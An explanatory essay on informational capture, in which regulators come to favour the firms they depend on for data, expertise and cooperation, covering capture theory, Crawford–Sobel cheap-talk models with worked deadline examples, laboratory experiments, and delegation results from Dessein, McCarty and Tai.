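# Informational capture: how regulators who depend on firms for knowledge and access are influenced by them

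## What informational capture is and why regulators depend on firms

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift away from serving the public and towards serving the industry it oversees. People worried about it before the term existed. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. Olney predicted that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. In 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed a general theory that industries acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit.

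Most theories explain regulators' drift towards firms' interests by favours. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) list bribes (which they think are feasible but not common), the hope of a later job with a regulated firm or its lawyers, friendships, an industry's willingness to refrain from criticising an agency in public, and campaign money or votes for the politicians who influence the agency. Informational capture is a lasting shift of a regulator's decisions towards a firm's interest that comes from relying on the firm for information or access, rather than from payment or jobs. In *Rethinking regulatory capture*, Agrell and Gautier (2012) describe firms that provide processed but biased information with "no strings attached", and a regulator that uses it because finding out for itself would cost more.

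Agrell and Gautier also argue that bribery and the "revolving door" between agencies and firms are uncommon. This is a stronger claim, and their earlier paper, *A theory of soft capture* (2010), relies on two studies from 1983 and 1992 for the part about the revolving door. The claim matters little here, because information can influence a regulator's decisions whether or not the prospect of a job does too.

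Informational capture overlaps with two related terms. Rilinger's (2026) encyclopedia entry on capture distinguishes material capture, which works through bribery or the revolving door, from cognitive capture, which shapes what regulators perceive and prioritize. Much informational capture is cognitive, but an official can also come to think like a banker out of admiration, without needing the bank's data. Legal scholars also use the term "information capture", which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) traces to Wendy Wagner. She uses it for the advantage that well-resourced participants in rulemaking gain from the volume of technical material they submit, which is only one of the mechanisms of informational capture.

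### The principal, the regulator and the firm

Formal accounts of capture usually involve three parties. The principal is the legislature or government that appoints the regulator and acts on its reports. The regulator investigates, reports and often writes detailed rules. The firm carries out the regulated activity and knows the most about it.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the principal is the US Congress and the firm is a monopoly that knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. The agency discovers which it is with a probability that depends on its investigation budget, and otherwise learns nothing. Congress sees the firm's total costs, its output and the agency's report, but cannot tell whether high costs reflect an expensive technology or managers who are not trying very hard.

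The firm profits from the regulator's ignorance of its costs. Suppose a water company can serve a town for either 80 million or 100 million a year, and only the company knows which. A regulator that must keep the water running and has no other information has to offer terms the company could accept if its costs were 100 million. If its costs are really 80 million, the company gains 20 million, as profit or as an easier life for its managers. Economists use the term "information rent" for what a firm gains because others do not know its true costs or risks.

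In the model, the firm wants its rent, the agency wants income from Congress, and Congress wants the largest total benefit to consumers, the firm and the agency. Congress dislikes rents because it has to fund them through taxes that distort the economy. If raising one unit of tax costs society an extra λ, a rent of U lowers welfare by λU. At λ = 0.3, the water company's rent of 20 million costs society 6 million.

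In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm has something to hide only when its technology is cheap and the agency has discovered this. If the technology has a one-half probability of being cheap and the agency's investigations succeed 60 per cent of the time, this happens in 30 per cent of cases. The firm can then reward the agency for reporting that it found nothing. Laffont and Tirole concede that their benevolent Congress is an oversimplification, since interest groups also try to influence its members. A more important assumption for informational capture is that the agency, given a budget, gathers information by itself. Real regulators often have to ask the firm.

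### Data, technical knowledge and cooperation

Not every regulator depends on firms for information. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) points out that government scientists can study earthquakes or the spread of a disease as easily as any company can, and that universities can tell an agency what a pollutant does to human lungs. A regulator comes to depend on firms when a rule has to control what happens inside a particular industry. It may then need their data, technical knowledge or voluntary cooperation.

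Data are records of what a product or process does, such as test results, accident reports, emissions and costs. Firms collect them in the ordinary course of business and can keep them secret. Chemical companies knew about the health risks of vinyl chloride emissions decades before government did, and tobacco companies had a similar lead on the dangers of cigarettes. Reproducing such data from outside can be slow and expensive, and it can fail. When David Kessler, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wanted to know whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes, one of the agency's laboratories tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost around the clock, but the results were useless. Staff then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have carried extra nicotine, without finding anything useful. Kessler got much more valuable information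 from inside the industry.

Technical knowledge is the understanding of how a product works and how its makers could change it. An agency may have complete test results and still lack this understanding. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, the US road-safety regulator had to work out how much of the blame lay with heat, underinflation, poor tyre design or the vehicles themselves. Earlier, when the same regulator was writing a performance standard for tyres, the experts who could answer its main questions worked in the industry, according to Stephen Breyer, a scholar of regulation who later joined the Supreme Court.

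Hiring people with this knowledge helps only for a while. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that such knowledge is spread across an industry, is sometimes unwritten, and goes out of date as the industry changes. Government may also be unable to hire these people. The same article cites the US Government Accountability Office, which in April 2025 found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise and blamed uncompetitive pay.

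Cooperation is the firm's willingness to give more than the law can compel. Legal powers often have gaps. The FDA, for example, had no general subpoena power for its tobacco rulemaking. An agency with that power must still know what to ask for, and a determined firm can challenge the demand through several stages of administrative and judicial review. Hostile questioning also tends to produce narrow answers. Coglianese and colleagues therefore highly value a source who will answer follow-up questions, explain how documents fit together, and look for what is missing. Reiss (2014) defends close relations between regulators and firms on similar grounds, arguing that they can improve an agency's information, raise compliance and prevent rules with bad side effects. Government testers of AI models need cooperation more than most, since developers can largely decide whether to give them access.

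A court can order a company to produce a file, so compulsion works best for getting data. It is a poor way to get an engineer's understanding, and it can't make a firm volunteer information that nobody thought to ask for.

A regulator that depends on an industry for information does not always depend on each firm in it. Manufacturers may all gain if none of them shares what it knows, but a company that could meet a strict standard cheaply may do better by telling the regulator that the standard is feasible and leaving its competitors to bear the cost. A regulator facing a single supplier, or firms with identical interests, cannot get information this way.

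### Advice the regulator cannot check, and evidence it can

Firms also supply both unverifiable advice, which the regulator cannot check, and verifiable evidence, which a firm can withhold but cannot fake, such as a complete record of crash tests. Suppose a car maker's engineers tell the regulator that fitting a new part to every model will take four years. The regulator lacks their knowledge of designs and production schedules, so it cannot tell whether they are right, mistaken or exaggerating. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" when the firm loses nothing by sending it.

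Laffont and Tirole's model contains only the second kind. Their agency holds "hard" evidence. If it has discovered the firm's technology, it can prove this to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot prove something false. In Agrell and Gautier's model, by contrast, the regulator's signal is "soft", meaning that nobody can be punished if it is inaccurate, and the principal can confirm that a report exists but not how good it is.

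A regulator should be suspicious of what is missing from evidence, and can sometimes draw conclusions from a gap. Advice can mislead through its content, so the regulator has to judge it by what it knows of the adviser's interests. Most submissions contain both evidence and advice. The crash-test record may be complete and genuine, but the assurance that those tests cover the conditions drivers will meet is an engineer's opinion.

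### When dependence becomes capture

A regulator can depend on firms for all of this and still decide against them. The FDA relied on sources inside the tobacco industry for what it learned about nicotine, and it was building a case for regulating that industry. So a diagnosis of capture needs more than proof of reliance. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer the most explicit standard. They define capture as a consistent or repeated bending of regulation away from what serves the public and in favour of the firms it covers, and they add that this must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

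1. State what the public interest requires, in terms definite enough that somebody could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

For the first step Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking to the statutes that Congress has enacted and the courts have upheld.

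Suppose the statute in the car makers' case requires the new part as soon as feasible, and the regulator, which has no schedules of its own, allows the four years the car makers say they need. To show that the industry distorted this decision, a critic would have to establish that a shorter period, say two years, was feasible, and that the car makers knew this and said four to gain time. To show capture, the critic would have to establish that this happened repeatedly. The regulator's dependence does not prove either claim, because it would have relied on the car makers' word just as heavily if four years were the honest answer.

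An industry's gain from a rule doesn't prove that it captured the regulator, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss make a similar criticism of how scholars use Olney's letter, which has been quoted for decades as proof that the railroads captured their commission. The letter shows that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected this to happen, but it isn't evidence that the commission did what he expected.

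No official in the car example need have done anything wrong. Carpenter and Moss require intent only from the industry, and they accept that officials may not be fully aware of how far an industry has shaped their behaviour. A conscientious regulator that asks the best-informed people available, records what they say and acts on it can still meet their full standard for capture if those people mislead it often enough. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, adds a psychological reason why public-spirited officials are vulnerable. People judge by the information that comes most readily to mind, and if most of it comes from industry, other policies become harder to imagine. The evidence he surveys is mixed. Some studies find that business dominance of the record produces outcomes that favour business, and others cannot confirm it.

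Informational capture also varies in strength. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regime were abolished or replaced. For example, capture would be weak if industry influence needlessly delayed a rule by two years but the rule then saved lives.

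Intent is the part of Carpenter and Moss's definition that fits informational capture least well. If the engineers sincerely believed their four-year estimate because nobody at the company had any reason to look for a faster way, the regulator would still write the same rule, and would still do so because it relied on them. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, but it can be informational capture as defined here if the pattern lasts. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, Wallach calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" and says that even the editors' best candidate, the old Civil Aeronautics Board, does not cleanly meet it. Carpenter and Moss admit that they may miss real cases, but they think careless accusations are the more common fault.

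Shapiro would make capture easier to establish. Many safety statutes tell an agency to protect the public as far as it reasonably can, so when an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, he would presume capture and leave the agency or the firms to rebut it. This presumption would apply to the sincere engineers, but also to a regulator that keeps agreeing with firms because they are right, which is fairly likely where firms know the subject best. It therefore seems a reasonable ground for opening an inquiry, but a poor one for concluding that an agency has been captured.

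Whichever standard an investigator adopts, influence is hard to establish because it is the difference between what a regulator did and what it would have done otherwise. Cary Coglianese stresses in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that this makes influence, unlike lobbying, unobservable. To identify informational capture, an investigator has to work out what the regulator would have decided had it known what the firm knew.

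## How much a regulator can learn from advice it cannot check

A regulator that hears "four years" from the car makers' engineers can still make a fair guess that the car makers would like more time than they need. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from an adviser like this. Most later work on cheap talk builds on the paper's model, which economists now usually call the Crawford–Sobel model.

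The model has one sender and one receiver, here a firm and a regulator, and it runs in three steps:

1. The firm learns a fact, such as how many months the new part will take. The regulator knows only the range of possible answers and how likely each one is.
2. The firm sends a message. It can say anything, and no message costs it more than another.
3. The regulator makes a decision, such as setting a deadline, which affects them both.

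The regulator wants the deadline to match the time the work really takes, but the firm wants it later by a fixed amount, the bias b, which both sides know. A deadline much later than the firm's ideal also hurts the firm, perhaps because it has already paid for new tooling and wants its competitors held to the rule.

Suppose the work could take anywhere from 0 to 120 months, with every value equally likely, and the firm wants six months more than it needs. If the regulator believed exact reports, a firm that needed 30 months would say 36. A regulator that expected this would subtract six, so the firm would say 42, and the regulator would learn to subtract twelve. This never settles, because whatever the regulator deducts, the firm gains by adding six months more than that.

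A firm that wants to exaggerate slightly may still report truthfully when the categories are broad, because the only exaggeration available is larger than it wants. Suppose the regulator accepts only "short", "medium" or "long" as answers, and responds with deadlines of 8, 36 or 88 months. A firm that needs 12 months would like 18. Answering "short" gets it 10 months less than it would like, and "medium" gets it 18 months more, so it truthfully answers "short".

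Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form, with the firm in effect reporting only which of several intervals the fact lies in. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The firm's exact words don't matter, so "four years" works as well as "medium" if both sides understand it to mean anything from 16 to 56 months. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected incorrect statements in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

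### Working out the categories

The boundaries at 16 and 56 months follow from the size of the bias, which is six months, or b = 0.05 when the 120 months are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the fact is t and the decision is y, the regulator loses (y − t)² and the firm loses (y − t − b)².

A regulator that knows only which category the fact lies in does best to choose the midpoint, since every value in the category is equally likely. A firm whose fact lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or firms just to one side of it would switch. Its ideal decision, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. For three neighbouring boundaries p, q and r, this means

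q + b = ½ [(p + q)/2 + (q + r)/2], which rearranges to (r − q) = (q − p) + 4b.

Each category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N categories are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) derive the same limit for the opposite case, in which the receiver wants a higher decision than the sender does.

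With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the firm and regulator can sustain at most three. The categories are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide, which puts the boundaries at 0.13 and 0.47, or 16 and 56 months. The deadlines of 8, 36 and 88 months are the midpoints of the categories.

In a category of width w, the regulator's average squared error is w²/12, and the fact falls in that category with probability w. Adding up w³/12 over the three categories gives an expected loss of about 0.016. A regulator with no advice would always choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Hearing one of three vague words from an interested party therefore removes about four-fifths of the loss. The typical (root-mean-square) error falls from about 35 months to about 15.

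The advice is most precise when it goes against the firm's interest. If the firm says "short", the regulator can narrow the answer to a range of 16 months, but if the firm says "long", the regulator can narrow it only to a range of 64 months.

Precision falls quickly as the bias grows:

| Bias b | In months, on the 120-month scale | Most categories possible | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
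| 0.01 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 30 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.25 the regulator learns nothing from the firm's advice, even though the firm still knows the answer and cares whether the deadline is roughly right. The regulator would also learn nothing from a firm that wanted the longest possible deadline whatever the facts, because that firm would always send whichever message would get it the longest deadline.

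These figures are upper limits. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments that shares the original paper's title, point out that equilibria with fewer categories also exist, including one in which the firm's advice is uninformative and the regulator ignores it. Sobel and Crawford show that, before the firm learns the facts, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most categories. This gives some hope that they will reach it, but a regulator and a firm that don't agree on what "medium" means may well do worse.

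### Less precise, but not misled on average

Because the regulator chooses the midpoint of each category, deadlines that are too long balance those that are too short. In the example, the average deadline is 60 months, the same as if the regulator knew every fact, so on average the firm gets none of the six extra months it wanted.

The lost precision also hurts the firm. Its expected loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the regulator knew the truth and acted on it. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) applies the same reasoning to banks whose analysts advise investors. If every investor allowed for the analysts' bias, a bank would want to separate its analysts from its deal-makers even if no rule required it, because the conflict of interest would only make its advice less useful.

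So a regulator can rely heavily on unverifiable advice without being captured by it. A regulator that knows the firm's bias and allows for it will set some deadlines that are needlessly long and others that nobody can meet, but these errors will not favour the firm on average. Informational capture occurs only if one of the model's assumptions fails or something outside the model makes the imprecision benefit the firm.

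### When decisions do tilt towards the firm

The simplest failure is that the regulator believes whatever the firm tells it. A firm that is sure of this can say it needs 36 months when it needs 30, and get 36, so the whole six-month bias passes into the decision.

Kartik and colleagues study the harder case of a firm facing both credulous and wary listeners. Suppose a car maker sends the same public estimate to many national regulators and cares only about their average response. If a fraction α of them believe the estimate, the firm exaggerates by b/α. If its bias b is six months and a quarter of the regulators are credulous, it adds 24 months, so a firm that needs 30 months says 54. The credulous regulators set 54, the others correct for the exaggeration and set 30, and the average is 36, which is what the firm wanted. If fewer regulators are credulous, the firm exaggerates more and still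 gets the average it wants.

When a firm advises a single regulator who may be credulous, it exaggerates so much that a credulous regulator would give it more than it wanted. The risk of overshooting limits the exaggeration and makes each claim correspond to one true figure, which a wary regulator can work out. The firm need only suspect that the regulator is credulous, even if wrongly. Anything that makes lying worse for the firm, such as a legal penalty, can have a similar effect. These results depend on there being no upper limit to what the firm could plausibly claim. If there is a limit, the regulator can work out the true figure only up to a point.

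Believing everything the firm says is sometimes the better policy. At b = 0.05, and ignoring the very top of the scale, a credulous regulator loses b², or 0.0025, while a wary one loses 0.016. The credulous regulator's decisions always lean towards the firm, but they stay close to what the facts warrant. In effect the firm makes the decisions, and some regulators choose that arrangement deliberately.

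Misjudging the firm's bias can also skew the regulator's decisions. Suppose the regulator believes the firm wants six extra months when it really wants twelve. The regulator still responds to "short", "medium" and "long" with 8, 36 and 88 months, but the firm now says "short" only if it needs less than 10 months, and "long" whenever it needs more than 50. The average deadline rises from 60 months to 64. If the firm instead had no bias, the same regulator would give it an average of 56 months, so an honest firm would get too little time on average because of its industry's reputation.

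Uncertainty about bias therefore helps some firms and hurts others. It shifts decisions towards industry as a whole only if regulators underestimate bias more often than they overestimate it. They may well underestimate it when it is hard to see, as when engineers sincerely believe their own estimate and so give a regulator little cause for suspicion.

The law can produce a tilt even when the regulator has judged the firm perfectly. If courts will strike down any deadline that the regulator cannot show to be achievable, a regulator that has heard only "16 to 56 months" has to set 56, the longest time consistent with what it knows, even though it would prefer 36. The firm will foresee this, so the categories change. When the regulator always chooses the top of a category, the same indifference condition makes the categories 2b wide, or twelve months, at their finest. The deadline then exceeds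 the time needed by six months on average, which is the full bias. As with credulity, the tilted decisions are more accurate than the wary regulator's (the expected loss is about 0.003), because the firm has less reason to be vague when the regulator's decisions already favor it.

A default helps a firm most when the agency cannot believe what the firm says. If an agency must prove that a rule is feasible before issuing it, and the only people who know whether it is feasible have a bias above 0.25, the agency learns nothing from them and cannot act. A firm that would rather have no rule can therefore gain from being too biased to believe, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model it would lose.

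### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely observe what a firm knew or how far its interests differed from the public's in real agencies, so economists have tested the model with paid volunteers. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji ran the first direct test in 1995. As Blume and colleagues describe it, four senders and four receivers were paired at random over twelve rounds, with four possible facts and four possible actions. When their interests were closer, senders passed on more information and receivers earned more, as the theory predicts. The model was less accurate about the categories senders would use, and when interests differed more, no equilibrium could explain what people did.

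Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a sharper version, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the number, and senders earned most if the action exceeded it by an amount, called the bias, that both players knew. No two people played each other twice. The table gives the correlations that theory predicts for the most informative equilibrium, then those Cai and Wang observed.

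| Bias | Number and message | Message and action | Number and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.00 → 0.21 |

Every column falls as the bias grows, which is the model's main prediction. But at the three larger biases, senders told more of the truth, and receivers trusted them more, than the theory predicts. The messages had some value even at a bias of 4, where the theory predicts they should have none.

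The rounds at that bias are the most relevant to capture because they show who gained from the extra trust. Senders averaged 36.9 points against a predicted 29.5, and receivers averaged 65.8 against a predicted 71.6. Senders sent the message "9" in 332 of the 580 rounds. The true number in those rounds averaged about 6.0, and receivers responded with an average action of 6.6, so they discounted the message heavily but not enough. Over all 580 rounds, the frequencies Cai and Wang report imply an average action of about 5.6 when the true number averaged 4.9. That gap is roughly a sixth of the shift of 4 that senders wanted.

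Receivers did not improve with experience. In a session of 31 rounds at this bias, they averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. They also did not seem to be deferring to expertise. The pattern hardly changed when Cai and Wang made senders less expert by giving them a signal that was sometimes wrong.

Cai and Wang's preferred explanation is that people follow the spiral of exaggeration and discounting for only a step or two. Some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them. More strategic senders add the bias, more strategic receivers subtract it, and few go much further. About three-quarters of the subjects fitted one of these types. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, found support for this by tracking senders' eyes in a similar game. Senders looked more at the payoffs for the true number, and less at the receiver's payoffs,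 than they would have if they were working out a full equilibrium. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort. Wang and colleagues favour effort, because where each sender looked tended to match how many steps that sender seemed to be reasoning through. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese subjects, though behaviour came closer to the theory in a simpler game with three possible numbers.

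If limited reasoning is the cause, the surplus honesty in these experiments may carry over to regulation less well than the surplus trust. A company that pays specialists to prepare its submissions can think further ahead than a student with a few seconds to choose a number, so regulators should not count on the same honesty. The surplus trust is more worrying, because receivers in these experiments knew the sender's bias exactly and regulators do not.

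Real advice also comes in sentences, and senders limited to a menu of numbers may have given falsely precise advice. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Senders saw a number between −100 and 100 and wanted the receiver to overshoot it by 40 or 80, which corresponds to b = 0.2 or 0.4. Some senders could send only a number, while others could type any message.

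Minozzi and Woon had expected free text to bring behaviour closer to the theory, but it moved behaviour further away. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Most typed messages named a precise figure, but some senders also insisted they were honest or appealed to fairness. In the rounds with the larger bias, where talk should in theory be useless, free text raised senders' average earnings by $1.16 a round. Receivers gained about 14 cents, too little to distinguish from zero.

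## Deferring to firms in order to use their knowledge

If car makers will tell a regulator only "short", "medium" or "long", the regulator can let them set the deadline instead. The public will then always wait six months too long, but the deadline will vary exactly with the facts, which no deadline based on vague advice can do.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to let a biased expert decide than to ask for the expert's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's own uncertainty. With the car makers' bias of 0.05, the public's loss is 0.0025 if the car makers decide. This is the same as if the regulator believed everything they said, and less than a sixth of the loss under a neutral regulator who only asks their advice.

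The relative advantage of deferring over asking for advice grows as the regulator's and firm's interests converge. When the bias b is small, the loss is roughly b/3 from vague advice and b² from deferring. At b = 0.01, these losses are about 0.003 and 0.0001.

The principal usually has to give up the decision completely to get this benefit. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One explanation is that a car maker that fears rejection will propose whatever the regulator is likely to accept, so the proposal reveals less about the company's schedule.

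Delegation also loses its advantage over taking advice when the decision is yes or no and the principal has no information of its own. In the model of *Accept or Reject*, both lead to the same outcome. The expert recommends some bad projects, but enough good ones that accepting is still better on average than rejecting, and a more biased expert gets more bad projects through. An agency whose only information is the applicant's recommendation has therefore handed over the decision in practice, even if an agency official signs the certificate.

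### A regulator who shares some of the firm's bias

Legislatures seldom let firms write their own safety rules, but they can choose who runs the agency. Dessein identifies cases in which the principal does best to give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose Congress appoints a former industry engineer who would like every deadline to be 3.6 months longer than the work requires, or 0.03 on the scale. The car makers want an extra 0.05, so they disagree with the engineer by only 0.02, and only this disagreement limits what they will tell the engineer.

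With a gap of 0.02, N categories are possible if 2N(N − 1) × 0.02 is less than 1. Five categories give 0.8 and six give 1.2, so the firm can communicate five categories, compared with three under a neutral regulator. Their widths are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. Summing w³/12 over the five categories, where w is the width of each, gives a loss of 0.0065 from imprecision. The regulator also adds 0.03 to every midpoint, which adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to the public's loss. The total is about 0.0074, slightly less than half the loss under a neutral regulator.

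This agency favours industry by 3.6 months on average, but replacing the engineer with someone neutral would more than double the public's loss. An observer who measured only the tilt might well call the agency captured.

At this bias, Congress would do even better with a regulator who agreed completely with the car makers, because the public's expected loss would fall to 0.0025. An intermediary is the best choice only when the firm's bias is larger. The table gives the expected loss under three arrangements.

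| Bias b | In months | Neutral regulator takes advice | Regulator shares half the bias | Firm decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 36 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
| 0.40 | 48 | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.160 |

When the firm's bias is above about 0.29, or 35 months, the public is better off if the regulator ignores the firm and picks the middle of the range than if the firm decides. Above about 0.35, it also doesn't help the public for the regulator to share some of the firm's bias.

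Dessein compares delegating a decision with asking the expert directly, but a principal can also take advice through an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official's information through a senior one. If the two officials are biased in opposite directions, the minister can learn more this way than by asking the junior directly, because the senior blurs the report and the junior then has less to gain from distorting it. The paper presents this as a reversal of Dessein's conclusion. The result at least means that a principal who wants a firm's knowledge need not always choose someone sympathetic to the firm.

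### When closeness brings no knowledge

The limit of 0.29 is a fraction of the range of answers the regulator considers possible. A bias of six months is small if the work could take from 0 to 120 months, but large if the regulator already knows the answer to within a year. With that bias, deferring beats an unaided guess only if the range is wider than about 21 months. A regulator that has learned a lot about an industry should therefore defer to it less, and one that already knows the facts has no reason to defer.

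In *The Benefits of Capture*, Reiss (2012) uses cases to defend close relations between agencies and firms. She argues that "capture" and "collaboration" describe the same kind of relationship, and that people choose between the words based on how close it is or how things turned out. She thinks scholars should study when closeness serves the public.

Reiss's favourable example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which waives penalties for airlines and staff who report safety problems. One scholar put the number of reports at about 900,000, and government auditors judged that the agency could not have obtained such data any other way. Reiss notes that fatal accidents have fallen dramatically since the 1960s, but she doesn't attribute the fall to the reports.

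She also reports that in 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes were found to be violating an FAA safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned of the cracks as early as 2003. But the agency's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest was close to the airline's senior managers, and FAA staff let the planes fly and even told the airline about inspections in advance.

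The reporting programme gave the FAA information it lacked. At Southwest, the agency already had the directive and its own inspector's warning, so friendliness towards the airline could only weaken enforcement. But an agency often needs a firm's help with one problem and has to punish the same firm for another, which is a difficulty for Reiss's position. Officials who have spent years earning a company's trust may find it hard to change their manner when they discover a violation.

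Deference is also dangerous when the principal misjudges the firm's bias. Suppose Congress lets the car makers set the deadline because it believes they want six extra months, when they want 48. The public's loss is 0.16, nearly twice the loss from setting the deadline without anyone's advice. If a regulator made the same mistake but kept the decision, and still responded to reports of "short", "medium" and "long" with deadlines of 8, 36 and 88 months, the loss would be about 0.091. Keeping the decision makes the deadline less precise if the firm is as moderate as it seems, but limits the public's loss if the firm is more biased than expected.

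### Industries that only the firms understand

Dessein's principal can make a sensible guess without the expert, but in some industries an agency may not be able to judge a rule's effects until it has seen a firm try something similar. The political scientist Nolan McCarty models this situation in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). A legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm, and the firm decides how much to invest in regulating itself. The agency can learn about its options only by monitoring the firm's efforts. McCarty's main result is that outcomes move towards what the firm prefers as policy becomes more complex.

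A simple calculation, with numbers and a formula that are not McCarty's, shows how this can happen without any deception. Suppose a bank's own risk controls leave it 10 units short of the safety that the public wants. The agency has watched these controls work, so it knows what they achieve. It can order a change of m units, but it becomes less sure of the effects as it moves further from what it has observed. If each unit of change adds c to the expected squared error, where c stands for complexity, the public's expected loss is

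(10 − m)² + cm,

which is smallest when m = 10 − c/2. At c = 4 the agency orders 8 units of change. At c = 12 it orders only 4, and at c = 20 or more it leaves the bank's controls alone. A perfectly public-spirited agency would do this, because the bank's existing practice is the only thing it has seen work.

The same calculation shows when a legislature would rather not regulate. If the bank is left alone, the public's loss is 10², or 100. Regulation reduces this loss by (10 − c/2)², which is 64 at c = 4 but only 16 at c = 12. Congress has to weigh that gain against the cost of the agency and a further loss that McCarty identifies. When the agency's preferences differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns to impose a policy the firm dislikes. If the agency's cost and this further loss total 20 units, Congress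 should regulate at c = 4 but not at c = 12. A friendlier agency would preserve more of the bank's own efforts but order less change.

McCarty's earlier chapter, *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), places the problem in the debate that followed the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to restructure finance by breaking up large banks or limiting the products they could sell, while their opponents wanted government to leave the industry's structure alone. The Dodd–Frank reforms mostly took a middle course, keeping the structure but giving agencies more capacity and power. If agencies can learn only by watching banks, extra staff will help less than supporters of the reforms hoped. Breaking up banks or restricting products would reduce the complexity, but the public would lose any benefits of the complex products.

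### Paying for new knowledge with influence

Firms also have to spend money to find things out, and they will spend more if they expect the results to change a decision. Most proposals against capture try to insulate agencies from industry. In *Harnessing Industry Influence* (2016), the legal scholar Laurence Tai argues that this insulation makes agencies less biased but also worse informed, because an industry that cannot influence a rule has little reason to pay for studies of it.

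His remedy is to start with a regulator who is biased against the industry and then let the industry lobby. Suppose the car makers can delay any deadline by six months by commissioning a detailed engineering study and arguing from it. If the regulator starts at the right answer of 36 months, the deadline ends up at 42. If it starts at 30, the deadline ends up at 36 and the regulator also has the study. A regulator insulated from the industry would also set 36, but nobody would have paid for the study, so the regulator would be less likely to know that 36 was right.

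In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai uses a formal model to distinguish lobbying that only wins an agency's sympathy from activity that also produces useful information. In the model, the principal who delegates regulation does best with an agency that can be swayed by information-producing activity but starts out more opposed to the industry than the principal is.

This seems to contradict Dessein, whose calculations favour a regulator who leans towards the firm, but the two address different problems. In Dessein's model, the firm already knows the facts and has to be willing to share them, so a sympathetic regulator helps. In Tai's, the firm has to be willing to pay for facts that nobody has yet, so it needs something to gain by changing the regulator's mind. A regulator who wants existing schedules from the car makers has some reason to be friendly, but one who wants them to run new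 tests may do better to start out doubting them.

Tai's evidence comes from rulemaking at the US securities and commodities regulators and from a 1984 hazardous waste law, whose "hammer" provisions would impose a default policy if the agency missed its deadline for writing a rule. In these cases, when rulemaking started further from industry's preferences, firms provided more information and liked the final policy less. A few selected cases can't establish how often this would happen, but they count against the idea that firms share information only with friendly regulators.

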